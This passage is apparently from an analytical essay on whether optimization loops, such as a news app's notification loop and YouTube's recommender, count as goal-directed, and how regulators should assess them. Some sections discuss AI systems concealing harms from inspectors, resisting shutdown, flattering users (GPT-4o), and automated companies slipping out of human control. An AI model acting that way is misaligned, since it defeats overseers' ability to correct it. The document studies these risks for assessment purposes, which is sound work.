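Collective agency can also be a matter of degree. In a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function. They compared their prediction errors with those of a baseline that ignored the changes.

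| How a country decides | Error as one agent | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Payments make honest votes worthwhile, and the total utility decides | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first rule maximizes the sum of the citizens' utilities, so a country under this rule acts exactly as a single agent would, and the small error comes from estimation. A country run by a random citizen has no stable preferences to estimate. One could apply the same approach to the news app by fitting a single utility function to the loop's behaviour, changing what raises opens, and checking how well the function predicts the templates that follow.

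Members that share a goal don't necessarily form one agent. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each gets 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. A single agent in charge of both choices would always get 2 points. But if both members currently choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so the pair can get stuck. The notification loop gets stuck in the same way when a question mark and a shorter text each lower opens but together raise them, so it isn't a best-response agent for opens in the strict sense. The framework also allows weaker standards of rationality, such as choosing a template that no single edit would improve, and the loop could still be an agent under one of those.

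### Groups whose members are not agents

Jørgensen and colleagues write mainly about groups of agents, but their formal conditions don't require the members to be agents. The detailed graph can contain any mechanisms, so the conditions can cover a loop made only of parts that aren't agents.

They prove that a group follows the same policy in every circumstance, and so can't be a "non-trivial" agent, if none of its members' mechanisms responds to any of the others, the strong version of the coarse graph is valid, and the translation preserves all the information on which the group's decision depends. The notification loop is clearly in this position over a single hour, when the template and the ranker's weights are fixed. Over several months both respond to readers, so the result no longer rules out a collective agent. To establish that there is one, somebody would have to construct the coarse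 graph and check that its predictions hold.

The framework also describes systems that have reached equilibrium and, by the paper's own account, isn't well suited to systems that are still learning. The news app may never reach equilibrium, because its readers' habits keep changing along with its texts.

### Asking for a model of outcomes

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) starts from the causal definition and adds further conditions. Under its definition, a system has functional agency if it generates actions toward an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. All three come in degrees. For example, the representation can consist of correlations, knowledge of what an action would cause, or the ability to imagine what would have happened otherwise. In the paper's table, a thermostat has no model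 of outcomes and doesn't adapt, a language model has correlations between prompts and responses, and a person has all the listed abilities.

The second condition matters for selection loops. A loop without a ranker, which tests random variants and keeps the winners, passes the causal test because its templates adapt to readers. But it has no functional agency, because nothing in it represents what a new text would do. Adding the ranker gives the loop a simple model of how texts relate to opens, which is probably enough for a low grade of functional agency. Neither loop qualifies with respect to what readers know.

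Requiring a model would help in predicting how a system will act in a new situation, because a model can supply a prediction before any trial. The requirement matters less for predicting what the templates will look like in a year, because a loop without a ranker can arrive at similar templates, only more slowly.

### The observer's choices

All these results depend on where the investigator draws the boundary and which variables she includes. Jørgensen and colleagues cite two 2025 papers whose titles state this objection: *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by Abel and colleagues, and *Goal-Directedness Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Rajcic and Søgaard.

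Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the graph instead leaves out correctness, the thermometer becomes the goal. A similar omission could mislead someone studying the news app. If readers tap out of curiosity, and her graph includes wording and what readers know but leaves out opens, the test will identify keeping readers uninformed as the loop's goal.

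MacDermott and colleagues add that the causal test can give different answers for essentially the same model, depending on whether the investigator labels some variables as mechanisms. MEG doesn't need those labels, but it has an equivalent weakness because its score depends on which outcome the investigator chooses to measure. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if the "outcome" is its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure how far a language model is directed at the text it produces. If the investigator doesn't measure the outcome that a system really pursues, the score can be misleadingly low.

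Although the results depend on these choices, two investigators who agree on the variables, the boundary and the length of time can repeat each other's experiments and should get the same answer. "No agent within an hour" and "an agent over several months" are both correct descriptions of the notification loop because they answer different questions. The experiment can't settle which question to ask.

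A related objection is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, just as any outcome ranks highest in some ordering. MEG avoids this problem if the investigator leaves the system's own actions out of the outcome. She could also penalize complicated utility functions. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that everything is a perfectly rational agent if its utility is constant. Their "non-trivial" condition excludes systems that never change their behaviour, but a component with constant utility would still satisfy it by changing its behaviour in some pointless way. As with orderings, the investigator has to name the utility function in advance and check whether it predicts anything.

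### Running the tests on a real loop

| Test | What it would take in the news app | What the paper applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Reverse which templates raise opens and wait for the loop to adapt | Worked examples, including the mouse and the recommender |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Choose an outcome and find out what other choices would have led to | A simulated walker on a grid |
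| Jørgensen and colleagues | Build a detailed and a coarse model and compare them under many changes | Actor-critic learning and simulated votes |
| Miehling and colleagues | Judge how the loop acts, models outcomes and adapts | Graded examples, from a thermostat to a person |

None of these applications is a deployed pipeline. Jørgensen and colleagues mention others' attempts to measure the goal-directedness of agents built on language models. Those attempts are closer to practice but still concern single agents.

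The swap in the delivery software would be fairly easy to run on the news app. The operator would need two separate groups of 400,000 users for about two months. If the ordinary copy has an even chance of losing the name each week, it would keep the name for all eight weeks in only one run out of 256, so a lasting difference between the copies would be hard to attribute to chance. Readers in both groups would mostly get the kind of text they already get.

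Measuring MEG requires the ability to try other policies in the same environment, not just a record of past behaviour. An A/B test provides part of this, because it shows how many opens each text got during the week. But the platform chose its winner from those same counts, so scoring it against them would make it look almost perfectly directed at opens, even if most of the differences were noise. The operator would have to show both texts to a new group of users to find out which one really gets more opens. Measuring how the rejected texts would have affected readers after a year would require a separate group that received those texts all year.

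## Whether risk assessment should treat a loop as goal-directed

Companies and regulators usually have to decide how to assess a loop before anybody has experimented on it. If they put it in the same risk class as AI agents, which people already expect to pursue goals, they will ask what happens when somebody tries to stop or redirect it. Otherwise, they may only check each component for faults, as they would with payroll software.

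### The argument from obstacles

The argument for using the same class starts from the premise that goal-directed systems are dangerous because they reach an outcome despite obstacles. Repairing a fault in ordinary software stops the harm, but a system that pursues a goal may find a way around the repair, as it would around any other obstacle.

The other premise is that some selection loops do this too. The news app's loop, for example, drops a name again after an engineer restores it. Such a loop would then belong with the other systems that people can't correct by fixing one part.

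The premise about obstacles is the weaker one, because a system can get past obstacles, as floodwater gets past sandbags, without belonging in the same class as AI agents. Persistence is still a good reason to assess the whole system, just as flood engineers study the whole river and not only the sandbags. But the danger also depends on how many kinds of obstacle the system can overcome. An agent that can get around an obstacle nobody foresaw is more dangerous than a template generator with a fixed list of edits.

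### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people can lead at different times without changing the destination. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one member away. Critch suspects the same is true of some dangerous developments in AI, so shutting down one system or company might not stop them.

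Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, explains "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles. To understand why a market fails, it can be more useful to ask whether it has monopolies and who regulates it than to study one firm's behavior. The news app's components also have roles. The texts would still lose their names if the company bought a different ranker or had an editor apply the adoption rule by hand.

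Critch's main illustration is a story in which companies automate their management to keep up with rivals. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. In a second version, engineering is automated first. In a third, some banks automate and keep up, and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and stricter countries give in. All three end the same way because competition penalizes whoever automates less. Critch describes this competition as a control loop and argues that people can predict some features of the outcome without knowing who will do what.

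This supports the premise that a process without a goal of its own can overcome obstacles. But Critch declines to treat such processes as agents, because he thinks the confusion would outweigh the benefit. He recommends looking for control loops as well as agents. Someone who focuses on agents would try to give every AI system a strong preference against harming people, while someone who focuses on the process would try to reduce the competitive pressure. Critch wants both. He adds that some of these processes are good, such as competition between providers of regulation.

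Critics of the essay replied that the AI systems in the story are simply failing their owners. They argued that an automated chief executive is badly designed if it keeps its board content from day to day while the company moves away from what the board really wants. If companies could build executives that served them properly, the critics said, the disaster would not happen. Critch answered that the boards themselves would tell their executives to stop consulting them, because consultation slows a company down. Each board would want the others to stop giving this instruction, but none would want to be the first to stop.

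One critic also thought the competitive pressure was too weak. By this critic's estimate, a party that reinvests 95% of its income in an economy where the average is 99% would lose only about half its share of the world while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (Simple compound growth gives a loss of about a third, which makes the objection slightly stronger.) Critch agreed that looking after people would cost little in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a much larger advantage early on. Another critic expected a few powerful governments to step in because their own AI advisers would warn them of the danger.

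Nobody has data on a world like this, and Critch's stories only illustrate his claim. The German petrol stations are better evidence that structure can matter more than any single component, because in the smallest markets margins rose only when every station adopted the software. The objection about badly designed agents is weaker for the notification loop. Its ranker predicts which notifications people will open and its platform applies the rule correctly, so neither fails its owner as an executive can. The rule is at fault, and Critch and his critics would presumably all change it.

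### Strong optimization without an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) argues that the danger comes from optimization, and that agents are only its most convenient tool. In the essay's story, a user asks a text-prediction model for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model has no memory or wishes and can't plan beyond a single answer. It replies with a short program that asks the model for ideas, asks it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code. The model proposes this program only because it is a good answer to the question. The user doesn't run it, but if he had, the pieces of code might have kept improving each other until together they formed a powerful agent.

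In the discussion below the essay, Veedrac compared a dog, which has goals but isn't especially dangerous, with highly optimized things that aren't agents, such as nuclear weapons. Richard Ngo objected to the claim that agency and optimization power are independent. He argued that in practice a system has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan, so the two can't be separated as neatly as the essay suggests. He also found the essay more like a story than an argument. Veedrac replied that the model in the story does produce its output step by step, but that being able to think of good next actions is still different from taking them.

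Ngo's complaint seems fair for the runaway part of the story, which has the least support. An exchange between Eli Tyre and Veedrac is more useful for assessing loops. Tyre pointed out that most highly optimized results, such as an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood, are harmless. Veedrac answered that such a result is safe because it comes from a very limited domain.

By that standard, the notification loop is a minor danger because it can only produce short texts. YouTube's loop has a wider domain because its language models write code. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* therefore gives an assessor a reason to ask how strongly a loop optimizes, and over what range of variants, before asking whether it has a goal. It doesn't give her a reason to treat every loop like an agent.

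### Planning, concealment and shutdown

The strongest argument against a shared class is that the behaviours people fear most from AI agents seem to need a model of the future. These behaviours are planning ahead, concealing what they are doing and resisting shutdown. The news app's test platform has no such model, so it can't hold back a harmful text until an inspector has left, or prepare for the operator switching it off. An assessor who treated it as an agent would waste time looking for intentions it can't have.

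One reply is that selection can produce something like concealment without a plan, as it produced moths that look like bark. Suppose half the texts that get the most opens would also raise unsubscriptions by 5%, and the other half do no harm. Because unsubscription counts are noisy, the guardrail passes about 20% of the harmful texts and 60% of the harmless ones. About a quarter of the texts that the app adopts are then harmful, even though all of them passed the guardrail. Nothing checks for harms that don't lead people to unsubscribe.

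People around a loop can also make it hard to switch off, even if none of its components has the goal of surviving. Amazon kept pop-up advertisements for months because they won their tests, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users protested its removal.

Even so, the objection holds for the plain notification loop. Selection favours texts that pass existing checks, whereas a planner can prepare for checks it has never faced. A surprise inspection with a new measure of harm should therefore work well against the loop, though it may not work against a planner. The objection is weaker when language models write the loop's variants, because they may be able to predict how both users and the inspector will react.

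### A class that includes markets and evolution

The label "goal-directed" would also cover too much. Markets keep reaching certain outcomes despite obstacles, and so does natural selection in a stable environment. If both count as goal-directed, an assessor learns very little from knowing that a particular loop does too.

A defender can answer that markets do need supervision and already have it. Critch counts economies and wars among his processes, and Gilbert thinks the idea may require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. The defender can also restrict the class to systems that an organization operates and can switch off. Unlike natural selection, the news app's loop has an owner, logs and a budget, so it would stay in the class.

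That restriction is sensible. It picks out the loops for which somebody can reasonably demand an assessment, whether or not those loops have goals. Governments also regulate markets without first deciding whether a market is an agent.

### Who is responsible

Treating a loop as goal-directed could also let a company blame its algorithm, because people who think of the loop as an agent may forget who chose the metric. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) discusses critics who consider AI agency a myth that hides people's decisions and labour. Chan and colleagues share the critics' concerns but argue that people who rule out agency in AI systems won't notice when they are giving up their own agency.

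Chan and colleagues treat agency and responsibility as separate matters. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring if an employee causes harm, even though the employee is an agent. They use the word "agency" deliberately, to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They also cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which people tended to hold the developers, not the robots, morally responsible.

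The legal reply is convincing, since a law can hold a company responsible for its loop whatever the loop is called. The survey is weaker support, because opinions about fictional robots may not predict what people think after a company's lawyers have explained a real failure. But refusing to call a loop goal-directed can also help a company, which could argue that none of the loop's components had a harmful goal, so nobody intended the harm or could have foreseen it.

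### Separate properties instead of one label

A third position drops the yes-or-no question and scores separate properties. Chan and colleagues don't define an agent. Instead, they list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
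- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that build on one another to reach a goal, or predicts over a long period.

Chan and colleagues compare two ways of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. They call a factory robot autonomous but not agentic, because it may run for months without an operator but affects only the product it is meant to make.

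*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adopts these characteristics because no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. It found that only 19.4% of the systems it lists disclose a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% report an external safety evaluation.

The plain notification loop gets mixed scores. It affects readers without a person in between, and it acts as if it had been designed to raise opens, which it was. But its list of edits gives it little freedom in how to raise them, and it doesn't plan. The withheld information doesn't affect its goal-directedness score, because nobody chose withholding information as a quantifiable objective.

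Four more properties help assess selection loops. Speed is how fast the loop tests and adopts changes. Reach is how many people the changes affect. Human veto points are the places where somebody can stop a change. They overlap with directness of impact but need to be counted separately, because a veto that nobody uses provides no protection. Recovery when blocked is how reliably an outcome returns after somebody prevents it.

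The table gives scores on all eight for the process that released the April 2025 GPT-4o update and for YouTube's self-evolving recommender. The scores are rough judgments based largely on the companies' own accounts.

| Property | GPT-4o release process | YouTube's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | High: the reward signals scored answers without prescribing them | High: the agents choose and code the changes |
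| Directness of impact | Low before launch, since staff decided on the release | Medium: an agent starts live tests, and engineers review the metrics |
| Goal-directedness | Medium: several signals and metrics, which staff weighed against each other | High for the company's chosen metrics |
| Long-term planning | Low in the training and tests; unknown for the model itself | Medium for experiments, which build on past results; unknown for viewers' habits |
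| Speed | Slow to prepare (five major updates in a year), but rolled out in two days | Fast: roughly 100 experiments a week; rate of launches unknown |
| Reach | Hundreds of millions of users | Potentially everyone who uses the part of the site that changes |
| Human veto points | Several, but staff overrode the testers' doubts | Review of the final metrics; how often engineers reject a change is unknown |
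| Recovery when blocked | Partial: the company withdrew the update, but users' preferences remained | Unknown |

These scores suggest different remedies. The GPT-4o process had enough veto points, so adding another would have helped less than a rule enforcing the existing ones. At YouTube, speed is a bigger concern. Spending an hour on each of 100 experiments a week would occupy two or three full-time reviewers, and they would also need evidence other than the metrics the agents are trying to raise.

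An assessor should not add the eight scores together, because a slow system that plans well and a fast one that doesn't plan at all could get the same total but need different safeguards. The scores also have no agreed scale, so a company that grades itself can easily justify a "medium". A law eventually needs a yes-or-no answer about whom it covers, but it can base that answer on something easier to establish than whether a system has a goal.

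### A model or a whole pipeline

The choice between these positions matters in practice mainly because it affects what the assessor examines. If she examines only the news app's ranker, she will find a program that predicts opens fairly well. She will see the drift only if she also examines the generator, the adoption rule, the nightly refit and the readers. Similarly, each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial by itself.

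The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) takes the wider view without mentioning goals. Article 34 requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks from "the design or functioning of their service and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", and from the way people use the service. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that this requirement applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The news app would probably be too small, but YouTube qualifies. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the list of factors companies must consider, which begins with the design of recommender systems and any other relevant algorithmic system.

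Companies have to repeat the assessment at least once a year, and before they introduce a function that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks. A selection loop could easily adopt fifty tiny changes in a year without triggering the extra assessment, because probably none of them would be critical by itself. The yearly assessment can catch their combined effect, but only if the company compares the service with a version from before the changes.

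Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, with attention to the measures' effects on fundamental rights. The options listed in Article 35 include testing and adapting recommender systems, according to PPC Land's *systemic risk*. Companies have had little guidance on good practice. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the Board's first report, says the report identifies no best practices and doesn't judge whether platforms comply.

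The Commission has begun to apply these rules to features that keep people watching. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that in February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach over its infinite scroll and other features that could put users into "autopilot mode". On 6 November it made another preliminary finding, about the algorithm behind TikTok's "For You" feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can be harmful if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The finding covers both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its measures against it.

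The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). The Commission didn't need to show that the algorithm was aiming to make users sad in order to suggest these changes to the pipeline. TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate", as quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok can still defend itself before the Commission decides, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

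The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, focuses on models instead. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should assess each one for risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They should also consider the model's tools and how much human oversight it has, so an assessment of Gemini could take a pipeline like YouTube's into account. The code doesn't apply to the news app's plain loop because the loop contains no general-purpose model.

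The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also focuses on models. It tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model could score low on all of them while a company's tests kept selecting for flattery. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, which widens the check on each new model. But models could still drift over a series of updates that each passed by a small margin, unless somebody also compared the latest model with a much older one.

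### Tests that an assessor could run

Assessing a whole pipeline requires experiments on that pipeline. The formal tests of agency show what to look for, but an assessor can also learn a lot from simpler tests.

One test an assessor can run is to give a copy of the loop a different metric, try it on a separate group of users, and check whether the outcome that worries her still appears. For example, OpenAI could have trained a version of GPT-4o without the thumbs-up signal and compared how much the two versions flattered people. If the flattery had stayed the same, something other than that signal would have been the cause.

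The result applies only to the new metric she tries, which may have side effects of its own. Habits can also outlast the metric that produced them. Readers who learned to tap on teasers may keep doing so for months, so a copy of the loop that starts with them can differ from one that starts with new readers.

An assessor can test recovery directly by blocking the route the loop favours. Suppose the assessor forbids templates without a name. If the loop then starts to leave out what the person said, and opens return to their earlier level, it has reached the same result another way. This test would be useful at TikTok if the company stopped using viewing time. Likes and replays probably correlate with long viewing, so a recommender that relied on them might produce much the same feed.

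If opens do not recover, that proves little, because the generator may lack the right edit or two months may be too short. Opens can also recover because of a big news story, so the assessor needs an unblocked copy of the loop for comparison. If a language model writes the variants, an instruction to keep the name tests both what the loop selects for and whether the model obeys, so it would be better to enforce the ban in code.

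A company can measure the combined effect of a year of small changes by keeping a randomly chosen group of users, called a long-term holdout group, on the original version. In the news app, the holdout group would keep getting "[Name] responds to [event]", and the assessor would compare what they and the other users know about the news and how many in each group have left. If 20% of the holdout group leave in a year, about 26,000 users in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 21% four times out of five. The strict weekly test on unsubscriptions would need 25 million per group, because far fewer people leave in a week than in a year and the effect to be detected is smaller.

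A holdout group measures the combined effect of all the year's changes but doesn't show which one caused the damage. It also keeps some people on an old product that may be worse in other ways. If the two groups share a ranker that learns mostly from readers of teasers, the ranker will affect the holdout group too, and the comparison will understate the change. By the time the result arrives, millions of people may have used the new version for a year.

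None of these experiments account for users influencing each other. Readers discuss the news, and publishers adapt their headlines to what gets opened. These effects reach both groups, so a comparison of individual users misses them. The assessor can instead randomize whole communities, for instance by giving every reader in one town the old texts and every reader in another the new ones.

This costs a great deal of precision, because people in the same town resemble each other. Take 100 towns with 2,000 users each, and suppose that differences between towns account for 1% of the variation in what readers know. The 200,000 users then provide about as much information as

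200,000 / (1 + 1,999 × 0.01) ≈ 9,500

independent ones. Towns also aren't sealed off, since people have friends elsewhere and follow the same national publishers. An effect that spreads through the whole country, such as a change in how every newspaper writes headlines, would still be invisible.

An outsider can't run any of these tests without the company's cooperation. People vs Big Tech, a campaign group, notes that the limits of external audits have led to arguments over whether recommender design or natural patterns in human behaviour cause the harms that auditors observe. It wants platforms to give regulators and researchers technical information, including a description of how the parts of their systems fit together. That would help an assessor decide which route to block or which metric to change, but only the platform can assign its users to the groups. The Commission has suggested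 that TikTok test its algorithm regularly. This could produce such experiments if the Commission also specifies which outcomes TikTok has to measure, since tests that measure only engagement wouldn't detect effects on sadness.
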